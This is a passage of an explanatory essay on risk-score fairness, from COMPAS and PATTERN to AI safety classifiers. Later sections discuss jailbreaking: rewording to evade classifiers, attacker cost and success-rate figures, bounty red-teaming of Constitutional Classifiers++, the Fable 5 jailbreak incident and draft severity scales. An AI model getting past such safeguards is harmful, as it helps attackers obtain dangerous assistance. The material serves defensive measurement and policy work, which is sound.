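In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested the score on real outcomes. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases, and matched them with criminal records through April 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of it.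 The results below are for 6,150 people:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score (precision) | 63% | 59% |

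ProPublica based its claim of racial bias largely on the two middle rows. Black defendants with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score.

Differences in criminal history explain only part of this. Chouldechova (2017) found in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

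ProPublica also misapplied its two-year cut-off and so kept too many people with new arrests in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the true two-year recidivism rate at 36.2%, against 45.1% in ProPublica's data. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it would lower precision, which depends on the base rate, from 61% to about 52% across all defendants.

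### The replies

Northpointe replied that a medium or high score was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants, as the last row of the table shows.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed ProPublica's data with the usual test for bias in educational and psychological testing. It asks whether a given score means the same risk in each group, a property called calibration. The shares with a new arrest were similar:

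| COMPAS band | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Once a statistical model included the score, adding race didn't significantly improve its predictions. The AUROC was also similar for white defendants (0.69) and Black defendants (0.70).

Another objection from Flores and colleagues was that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, but Broward County was using it on people awaiting trial. That seems a fair criticism, though it applies to the county at least as much as to ProPublica. They also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. But when they counted only high scores as predictions of a new arrest, the false positive rates were 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the ratio between them grew.

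Both sides' main figures hold up. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and its false positive rates were very unequal.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that these two facts are connected. For a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, PPV is the precision, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate.

1. In this group, $pN$ people reoffend. The score flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ of them.
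2. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones. At a precision of 0.6, for example, that is two false flags for every three correct ones.
3. The number of false flags is therefore $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN \times (1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$.
4. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

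Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 325 | 195 |
| False flags | about 217 | 130 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | about 43% | about 19% |

Suppose two groups are the same size, but more people in the first reoffend. If a score has equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups, it makes more correct flags in the first group and therefore more false ones. The first group also has fewer people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is higher. When base rates differ, a score that makes false positives therefore can't have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

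A designer can choose which of the three measures to let differ between groups. In Broward County, keeping precision equal while cutting the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for instance by using a different threshold for each group. In the invented example, both groups could have a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 30%. A flag would then be right 68% of the time in the first group and 48% in the second, so a judge would have good reason to give it less weight in the second.

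The identity allows for a smaller gap than the one in Broward County. The difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest but only 52% of the white ones, which multiplies that ratio by another 1.4. Slightly higher precision for Black defendants brings the ratio down to about 1.9. A different threshold for one group could have changed the last two factors.

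### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. If he is right, a designer can give them up for calibration without making the classifier less fair.

One reason for doubt is that a group's false positive rate depends on who is in the group. Suppose the Broward police had arrested another 1,000 white people, who all scored low and were not arrested again. The white false positive rate would have dropped from 23% to 14%, and the racial gap would have widened, without any change in the COMPAS scores of the people already in the data.

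The false positive rate measures a burden that precision leaves out. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two penalties differed by a year, Black defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who wouldn't have. Unequal false positive rates are a good reason to look for a fault in the score and to ask whether the penalty is too harsh, but they don't prove that the score is biased.

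### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's result applies to flags at a chosen threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
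- **Balance for the negative class:** people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts every outcome perfectly. Nearly meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies whether an algorithm or a human judge assigns the scores.

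A little algebra shows why. Let $y$ be the average score of people who reoffend and $x$ the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

If two groups have the same $x$ and $y$ but different base rates, this can hold for both only when $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, a method can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless.

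### Security staff and everyone else

The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that scores AI requests. Suppose that security staff send 100,000 of the running example's 10 million daily requests and that 50 of the 100 dangerous requests come from their accounts, perhaps because attackers have stolen some of them. With a recall of 95% in both groups and 5,000 false flags in total, the service could equalise precision or the false positive rate:

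| | False flags a day | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal precision** | | | |
| Security staff | about 2,500 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Everyone else | about 2,500 | 0.025% | 1.9% |
| **Equal false positive rates** | | | |
| Security staff | about 50 | 0.05% | about 49% |
| Everyone else | about 4,950 | 0.05% | about 1% |

In the first case, harmless requests from security staff are about 100 times as likely to trigger a flag. In the second, a flag on someone outside security is almost always wrong, while a flag on security staff is right about half the time. The second case may also be unachievable, because the classifier would have to distinguish attack from defence very well within security work. A service that used separate thresholds to achieve it would probably have to leave more harmful requests from security staff unflagged.

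Some disparity between these groups is therefore unavoidable, but higher precision would shrink the gap in their false positive rates. If the service raised precision from 1.9% to 50% in both groups without losing recall, the false positive rate for security staff would fall from 2.5% to about 0.05%. They would still be about 100 times as likely as other users to get a false flag, but far fewer of them would get one.

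Other disparities are defects. One occurs when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. If a classifier's score of 0.9 meant a 1% chance of danger for security staff and a 5% chance for everyone else, the developer should recalibrate it. It is also a defect if a classifier treats groups with the same base rate differently, for example by flagging the same harmless questions more often when they are written in another dialect.

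A developer can't use the identity to tell which kind of gap they have, because it holds for every classifier, good or bad. To find out, they have to check calibration and compare matched requests.

The difference in base rates may also not be real, because COMPAS studies measure new arrests and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If half the people in each of two groups reoffended, but police arrested 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other, the apparent base rates would be 40% and 30%. A score could pass every calibration test on the arrest data and still overstate the difference between the groups. An AI company could make the same mistake if its reviewers searched security accounts more thoroughly than others.

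### PATTERN, a score that sets the rules

US federal prisons use PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which affects prisoners more directly than COMPAS does. It dates from 2019 and implements the First Step Act of 2018. It has one scale for any new arrest or return to prison and another for violent offences, with separate versions for men and women. Each scale sorts people into minimum, low, medium or high risk.

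Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release or transfer for every 30 days in which they qualify. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn five more days. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, people at medium or high risk must petition the warden to have their credits applied. The office also found that only about 75% of new prisoners got their first risk assessment on time.

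The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) is the fourth review of PATTERN and was the newest on the Federal Bureau of Prisons website in January 2026. The reviewers studied 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019 and found AUROCs of 0.745 to 0.776 for the last assessment before release. Within three years, about 10% of men rated minimum risk had a new arrest or returned to prison, compared with 31%, 59% and 78% at the three higher risk levels.

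The results for the general scale also illustrate Chouldechova's identity:

| General scale, medium or high risk counted as a flag | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate over three years | 47% | 31% |
| Precision | 68% | 61% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 64% |

Precision is fairly similar for men and women, but men have a much higher false positive rate and women a much higher false negative rate. On the violent scale, only 32% of the men at medium or high risk had a new arrest for violence within three years. Anyone rated medium or high on either scale loses the extra five days.

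The racial differences are harder to excuse. At the same score on PATTERN's general scale, Black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely to reoffend than white people, so the scale is miscalibrated and overstates their risk relative to white prisoners. The Justice Department changed the cut-offs between levels in 2022, and the National Institute of Justice reports that this reduced the racial impact. But new cut-offs don't change the reoffending rate that a given score corresponds to in each group. The Federal Bureau of Prisons is also trying to build a measure based on new convictions instead of arrests, which might remove part of the problem if police are quicker to arrest some groups.

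PATTERN also contained mistakes. An independent review of its data and code, published in January 2021, found discrepancies in how the tool defined, coded and scored its risk factors. The prisons first corrected the typing errors in the scoring forms but kept the old point values, and they adopted a rebuilt version only in 2022. The rebuilt tool had the same racial problem. According to the 2024 review, the prisons also count people on a waiting list for high-school equivalency classes as participants, although the developers had not.

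People also change levels for legitimate reasons. Between their first and last assessments, 30.5% of men moved to a lower level on the general scale and 3.0% to a higher one, as they got older, completed programmes or broke prison rules. These figures don't show how many people the scoring errors put in the wrong level. A company that corrects a faulty classifier should rescore old cases with both versions and count the changes, because ordinary movement between tiers can hide the effect of an error.

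The Federal Bureau of Prisons still uses PATTERN. Its *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026) directs staff to reassess prisoners regularly with an automated version of the tool.

### The selective labels problem

Acting on a risk label can make it impossible to check whether the label was right. If a judge detains a defendant with a high score, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime while free. This is called the selective labels problem, because we can see outcomes only for a selected group of people, and the score influenced who was selected.

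Suppose 1,000 defendants have high scores and 600 of them would reoffend if released. Judges detain 500, including 400 who would have reoffended, and 200 of the 500 they release reoffend. A researcher who studies only the people released will estimate a precision of 40%, when the true figure is 60%. Counting the detained people as non-reoffenders would lower the estimate to 20%. If the judges chose badly whom to detain, the estimate from released people could be too high instead.

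In part of its analysis, ProPublica counted only the time people spent outside jail. This corrects for some people being free for less time, but not for judges releasing the people who seemed safest to them.

The 2024 PATTERN review largely avoids the problem. The reviewers calculated the scores from old records after everyone in the review had left prison, so the scores couldn't have affected how the prisons treated them. Later groups will be harder to study because, under the 2026 policy, staff consider a medium or high risk level when deciding who gets into a programme first. If the programmes work, some people with accurate high scores won't reoffend, and their scores will look wrong.

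Blocking a request does the same thing. In the running example, the classifier blocks 95 dangerous requests a day, and if the blocks work, none of those requests leads to harm. A company that looked only for reported harm would find none among its 5,095 flagged requests and might conclude that all the flags were false. If it then trained a new classifier on those outcomes, the new classifier would learn to let dangerous requests through.

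Reviewers can still read a blocked request and judge whether the policy covers it, but they can't see how the model would have answered or what the user would have done with the answer. The company can find out how the model would have answered by running the request in a closed test environment and grading the result. If other safeguards are in place, it can also run a new classifier without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did in December 2025.

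For milder tiers, the service could skip the extra check for a small random share of flagged requests, such as 2% of those in a middle tier, and see what happens. This would give it an unbiased sample of what the check normally prevents. Doing the same with the strictest tier would be reckless, so the labels with the most serious consequences are also the hardest to test against outcomes.

### Loomis and secret scores

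People who think their label is wrong may want to know how the system arrived at it. A Wisconsin judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe kept its method secret and he couldn't challenge their accuracy. ProPublica reports that Northpointe told reporters the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

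The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the scores, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But it barred judges from relying on COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required reports containing the scores to carry warnings, including that the method is secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in 2017, so it set no national rule.

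A defendant who checks his own answers may notice that a form lists a conviction he doesn't have, but not that the formula gives convictions too many points. Independent reviewers found the mistakes in PATTERN's scoring because they had its data and code. PATTERN's point values are public, so a prisoner can at least recalculate his own score. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (Ballou, 2025), a federal judge considers the petition of a prisoner who argued that the tool itself doesn't comply with the First Step Act and that he was losing credits as a result.

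An AI service has a better reason for secrecy than Northpointe had, because attackers could use the details of a classifier to get around it. This justifies withholding the score and the threshold from users, but not from an independent auditor. The service could still tell a user who appeals which rule it applied and which text triggered the flag. Without that information, the programmer whose program crashes on certain files can only insist that she meant no harm.

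### Where the comparison fails

COMPAS predicts whether a person will reoffend, so checking a prediction can mean waiting two years to see what the person does. An expert can check a request label the same day, because the label usually records whether a written policy covers a text that already exists. Two experts may still disagree about the label, and the policy may be badly written.

No questionnaire can capture everything that determines whether someone will commit a crime, and COMPAS typically has an AUROC of about 0.7. A request classifier can do much better when the policy depends only on what the text asks for. It can then come closer to perfect prediction, which is an exception to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, and better training can shrink gaps between groups that would persist in a recidivism tool. If the right label depends on who is asking, missing information limits a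 request classifier too.

A company can also change its base rates by rewriting its policy. If it moves routine vulnerability scanning out of the strictest tier, the base rate for security staff drops, and the unavoidable part of their disadvantage may shrink too. So before the company accepts a gap as a consequence of base rates, it should check whether its rules class ordinary security work as dangerous.

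Labels on accounts are much closer to COMPAS scores. When a service marks a user as potentially high risk, it uses past behaviour to predict what that person might do, and rereading the old requests can't show whether the prediction is right. Any restrictions that follow also affect what the user does next, as detention does for a defendant.

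## Error rates when users try to cross the boundary

Someone whose request an AI service blocks can reword it and try again within a minute, whereas a defendant can't rewrite the criminal record behind a COMPAS score. The running example's recall of 95% applies to 100 dangerous requests as people wrote them on one day. Suppose one sender finds a wording that gets past the classifier and shares it, and all 100 senders use it the next day. Recall falls to zero even though the classifier hasn't changed, and the false positive rate stays at 0.05%. The number of flags drops from about 5,095 to about 5,000, but it varies by around 70 from day to day by chance, so the company probably wouldn't notice.

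A classifier with a 5% miss rate also offers little protection against a persistent user. If every rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the user would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. Real attempts aren't independent, and a service that counts flags might suspend the account first. But the chance of success still depends mostly on how long the user keeps trying and how much they learn from each failure, and ordinary traffic contains little information about either.

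### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem for decisions about people, such as school admissions. It describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant can then change his features, the facts the classifier uses, before he is classified. For example, a school might admit children partly by the number of books in their home, which predicts success until parents start buying books that nobody reads.

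Changing features has a cost. Let $f$ be +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and let $c(x,y)$ be the cost of changing from $x$ to $y$. Contestant chooses

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,\bigl[f(y) - c(x,y)\bigr]$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection to Contestant, so he changes his features only if he can get accepted for a cost below 2. Jury maximises the probability that the verdict on the changed features, $f(\Delta(x))$, matches the truth about the original ones, $h(x)$.

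In the simplest case, each set of features has an effort level, and moving to a better set takes effort equal to the difference between their levels. To accept exactly the people who started above a certain level, Jury should set the threshold 2 units higher. Honest applicants who started just above the original level must then also make an effort to reach the new threshold.

What people lose by gaming a classifier can also help its designer. A spammer who removes the link to malware may get an email delivered, but the email no longer does what he wanted. Similarly, an attacker who tones down a request until it contains nothing dangerous hasn't beaten a risk classifier. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using only a rough estimate of what spammers would lose by changing their reviews. It beat a standard classifier even when there was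 little gaming.

With more complicated cost functions, even approximating the best boundary closely is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to finding a local optimum, roughly a boundary that no small change would improve. Jailbreaks probably have these more complicated cost functions, because one odd phrasing may carry a very dangerous request across the boundary with almost no effort.

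### How honest users end up in the strict tier

Suppose a service scores requests from 0 to 100 for risk. Requests that score 60 or more before any rewording are dangerous, and the rest are harmless. Users can reword a request to lower its score, but each point takes effort or makes the answer less useful. They are willing to lower a score by up to 20 points to get a full answer. Of the day's 100 dangerous requests, 70 originally score between 60 and 80, and the rest score higher. The service also receives 20,000 harmless requests that originally score between 40 and 60.

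| Threshold | Attackers' behaviour | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nobody adapts | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Attackers reword when it pays | 70 | 0 |
| 40 | Attackers would have to reword by 20 points or more, so they don't | 0 | 20,000 |

At a threshold of 60, the classifier makes no errors until attackers adapt. The designer can stop them by lowering the threshold to 40, but then the 20,000 borderline users must reword their requests or accept the strict rules. The programmer whose program crashes on certain files might be one of them. Her request hasn't changed, but the service flags it because a request with her score could now be a disguised attack.

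Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost to honest people the social burden. Translated to this example, it is the average amount of rewording that a harmless request needs to get the normal rules:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{x'\,\text{gets normal rules}} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; x \text{ is harmless}\Bigr]$$

They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, any boundary that is more accurate against gaming than the one that would be best without gaming also raises the social burden. The designer can choose a threshold in between. If scores are evenly spread, a threshold of 50 would let through about half of the 70 adaptable attacks and affect about half of the 20,000 harmless requests.

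If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, the move to 40 is clearly worth it, even if no honest user rewords anything. Seventy misses then do as much harm as 700,000 false flags. But while the false-flag rate rises by an average of only about 0.02 points across all harmless requests, it rises by about 10 points for the 20,000 borderline ones.

Milli and colleagues also show that the burden can be greater for disadvantaged groups, and that the gap grows as the institution becomes more accurate. Suppose rewording takes twice as much effort for people writing in a second language. At a threshold of 40, rewording is worth the effort for them only if their request scores below 50. Those with scores between 50 and 60 therefore stay in the strict tier, while native speakers with the same scores get out of it by rewording.

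The example assumes that attackers know the threshold. Keeping it secret helps for a while, but Hardt and colleagues point out that secrets leak and that people can learn about a classifier from its outputs.

### Measuring effort instead of a miss rate

Attackers have so far broken nearly every safeguard tested, so how long a break takes is more informative than whether it is possible. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every system it tested, but the time needed varied widely. For some models, it rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

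FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures an attacker's effort in money. The nonprofit ran an automated toolkit against four models and estimated what an attacker would spend using it to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain. The toolkit found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

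These prices are for a low-effort attacker using one particular toolkit. For some models, attackers with more expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so a skilled person with other methods could spend less than $14,000.

Successes per thousand attempts is easier to calculate but harder to interpret. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan put the chance that a single attack on chemical weapons safeguards succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. But the rate depends on who is attacking. Someone who sends thousands of nearly identical attempts that fail lowers the rate without making the system any safer.

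The breadth of a jailbreak matters because a dangerous project usually has several steps, and one phrasing may work for all of them. Researchers look for broad jailbreaks by testing each phrasing on several target questions.

Even a broad jailbreak may produce poor answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions in the form that two jailbreaks required. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other, so the attacker in effect got a weaker model. This protection isn't reliable, however. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found that more capable models lose less performance. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1%, while the most advanced jailbreaks barely reduced the performance of the strongest models.

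### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

For each design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic offered bounties to red-teamers (people invited to attack its system) for jailbreaks that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk finding if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

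| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per thousand attempts | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

These rates are far lower than Gray Swan's 1.4%, but a finding here had to work on most of the questions, while Gray Swan counts a break within one attempt.

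The discovery times are also hard to compare. Red-teamers reported an average of 27 hours for each of the four jailbreaks that got every question answered on the first system, and 100 hours for the only one on the exchange classifier. High-risk findings took an average of 33 hours on the cascade, and the only one on the final system took 30 hours. However, the researchers note that the first high-risk finding took longer to appear on the final system than on any other.

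Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, made roughly 114 attempts an hour, and produced one finding. That is too few to establish that this system is the strongest design. If it were exactly as weak as the first system, 198,000 attempts would produce about four findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The tests also used different protected models, and the bounties and questions changed along the way. The improvement seems real, since nobody answered all eight questions, but its size is very uncertain.

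Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage cascade without finding a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a good reason not to read a zero in the table as evidence that no universal jailbreak exists, although the footnote doesn't concern the final system.

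### Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on Thursday evening about the report in which Amazon's researchers had got the model to find vulnerabilities and demonstrate an exploit. At least five other companies also contacted the government.

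On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

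Anthropic then reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. As in the one-dimensional example, the company moved the boundary to stop people who had adapted, and the classifier now flags more harmless coding as a result.

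The 99% figure applies to that specific technique. It doesn't measure how often someone would succeed after seeing the technique fail and changing it. Anthropic adds that when the technique still gets through, the answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

### A minor intrusion or an unreliable boundary

During the suspension, Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). Anthropic later used tests of other models to argue that the technique reached only into the safety margin. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

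Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the center agreed both were extraordinarily strong.

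The government was concerned instead about the underlying model's capabilities. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and an official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. A weak spot in the boundary is more serious when the model behind it is more capable, even if the first people to get through obtain nothing of value. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the finding as isolated.

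Anthropic has the better evidence about the harm, since weaker models that anyone could use gave the same help. But outsiders did get past the boundary within two days of launch, using a method that Anthropic's officials called relatively simple. It is also hard to describe the exploit demonstration as entering only the margin, because the rules Anthropic published in July class exploit writing as high-risk dual use, which it intends to block.

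The two sides mainly disagree about what the technique could have unlocked next. Settling this would require testing the technique and close variants on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it hasn't described such a test. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak is mildly reassuring, though its results came out four weeks after Fable 5 returned and probably apply to the strengthened version.

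### Grading a miss by its consequences

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The 0-to-4 scale it proposed in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, is a draft that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and capability gain is one of the four scores behind them:

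| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

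If capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Graders can raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

Recall counts the running example's five misses equally, even though one might be rated CJS-0 and another CJS-4. Each level on this scale is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1, and a developer who fixed 20 CJS-1 jailbreaks before one CJS-4 would have the priorities wrong. The same reasoning applies to the loss $L_{ij}$ for confusing two tiers, but here the misses are within a single tier.

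Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a common severity scale because they are a security problem nobody will ever fully solve. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 so that companies can decide what to fix first.

One weakness of Anthropic's draft is that its rule about capability gain closely follows the company's defence of Fable 5, and on Anthropic's own evidence the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0. Another is that a technique could get that rating because the people who found it tried only easy targets. Graders should test such techniques on harder targets before they stop scoring.

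Adding the scores may also rank jailbreaks badly. If each score runs from 0 to 4, a public, easy and broad trick that barely helps attackers could total 13, while a secret, hard-to-use jailbreak that gives expert-level help across many tasks could total 8. A grader can raise the second rating, but only by overriding the formula.

The discoverability score also creates an awkward incentive to publish jailbreaks. Publishing a jailbreak raises a rating that private reporting would have kept low. Anthropic wants to use severity to decide how to respond, so a researcher whose report is ignored may conclude that publishing will get a faster fix.

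Private reporting already frustrates some researchers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors write that labs listen to reports but contest their severity, set timelines alone and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he knows the process well but also has an interest in how it changes. A common scale would narrow these disputes but not end them, because someone still has to assign the scores, and the draft doesn't give that job to an independent body.

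In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, proposed its own CVSS-style framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the framework grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four scores in Anthropic's draft.

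## What can be guaranteed about misclassification

Red-teaming shows how hard a classifier is to break, but an operator may want to guarantee something more exact, for example that the classifier misses at most 5% of dangerous requests. Statistical methods can prove such guarantees under certain assumptions. More useful guarantees generally require stronger assumptions.

### An exact bound for a fixed classifier

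The simplest guarantee needs only a classifier that no longer changes and a random sample with correct labels. Suppose the 200 requests planted to test the running example's classifier, of which it missed 10, were a random sample of all those the promise should cover. The miss rate in the sample is 5%, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, gives the highest true rate $u$ that is still plausible. At that rate, a sample of $n$ requests would have only a 5% chance of containing $k$ misses or fewer:

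$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,u^{i}(1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

For 10 misses in 200 requests, $u$ is about 8.3%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is between zero and 8.3%, so recall is at least 91.7%. (When there are no misses, the formula gives the rule of three.)

The bound holds for small samples and for any classifier, but it covers only one classifier at one threshold. If the developer tries 20 thresholds on the same 200 requests and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

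### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to choose the threshold from the data and keep a guarantee. To limit misses, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Hold out some labelled dangerous requests that played no part in training the classifier, here 200.
2. Compute the average loss at each candidate threshold. A miss has a loss of 1 and a catch a loss of 0, so the average is the miss rate.
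3. Adjust the average by adding one imaginary request with the worst possible loss. Nine misses in 200 become 10 in 201.
4. Choose the highest threshold whose adjusted average is no higher than the target. If there is none, flag everything.

In symbols, with average loss $\hat R(\lambda)$ at setting $\lambda$, worst possible loss $B$ and target $\alpha$, the chosen setting must satisfy

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

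Here is an invented example with a target of 5%:

| Threshold | Misses among 200 | Miss rate | Adjusted miss rate | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 17 | 8.5% | 9.0% | 2,000 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5,000 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 4.5% | 4.98% | 6,000 |
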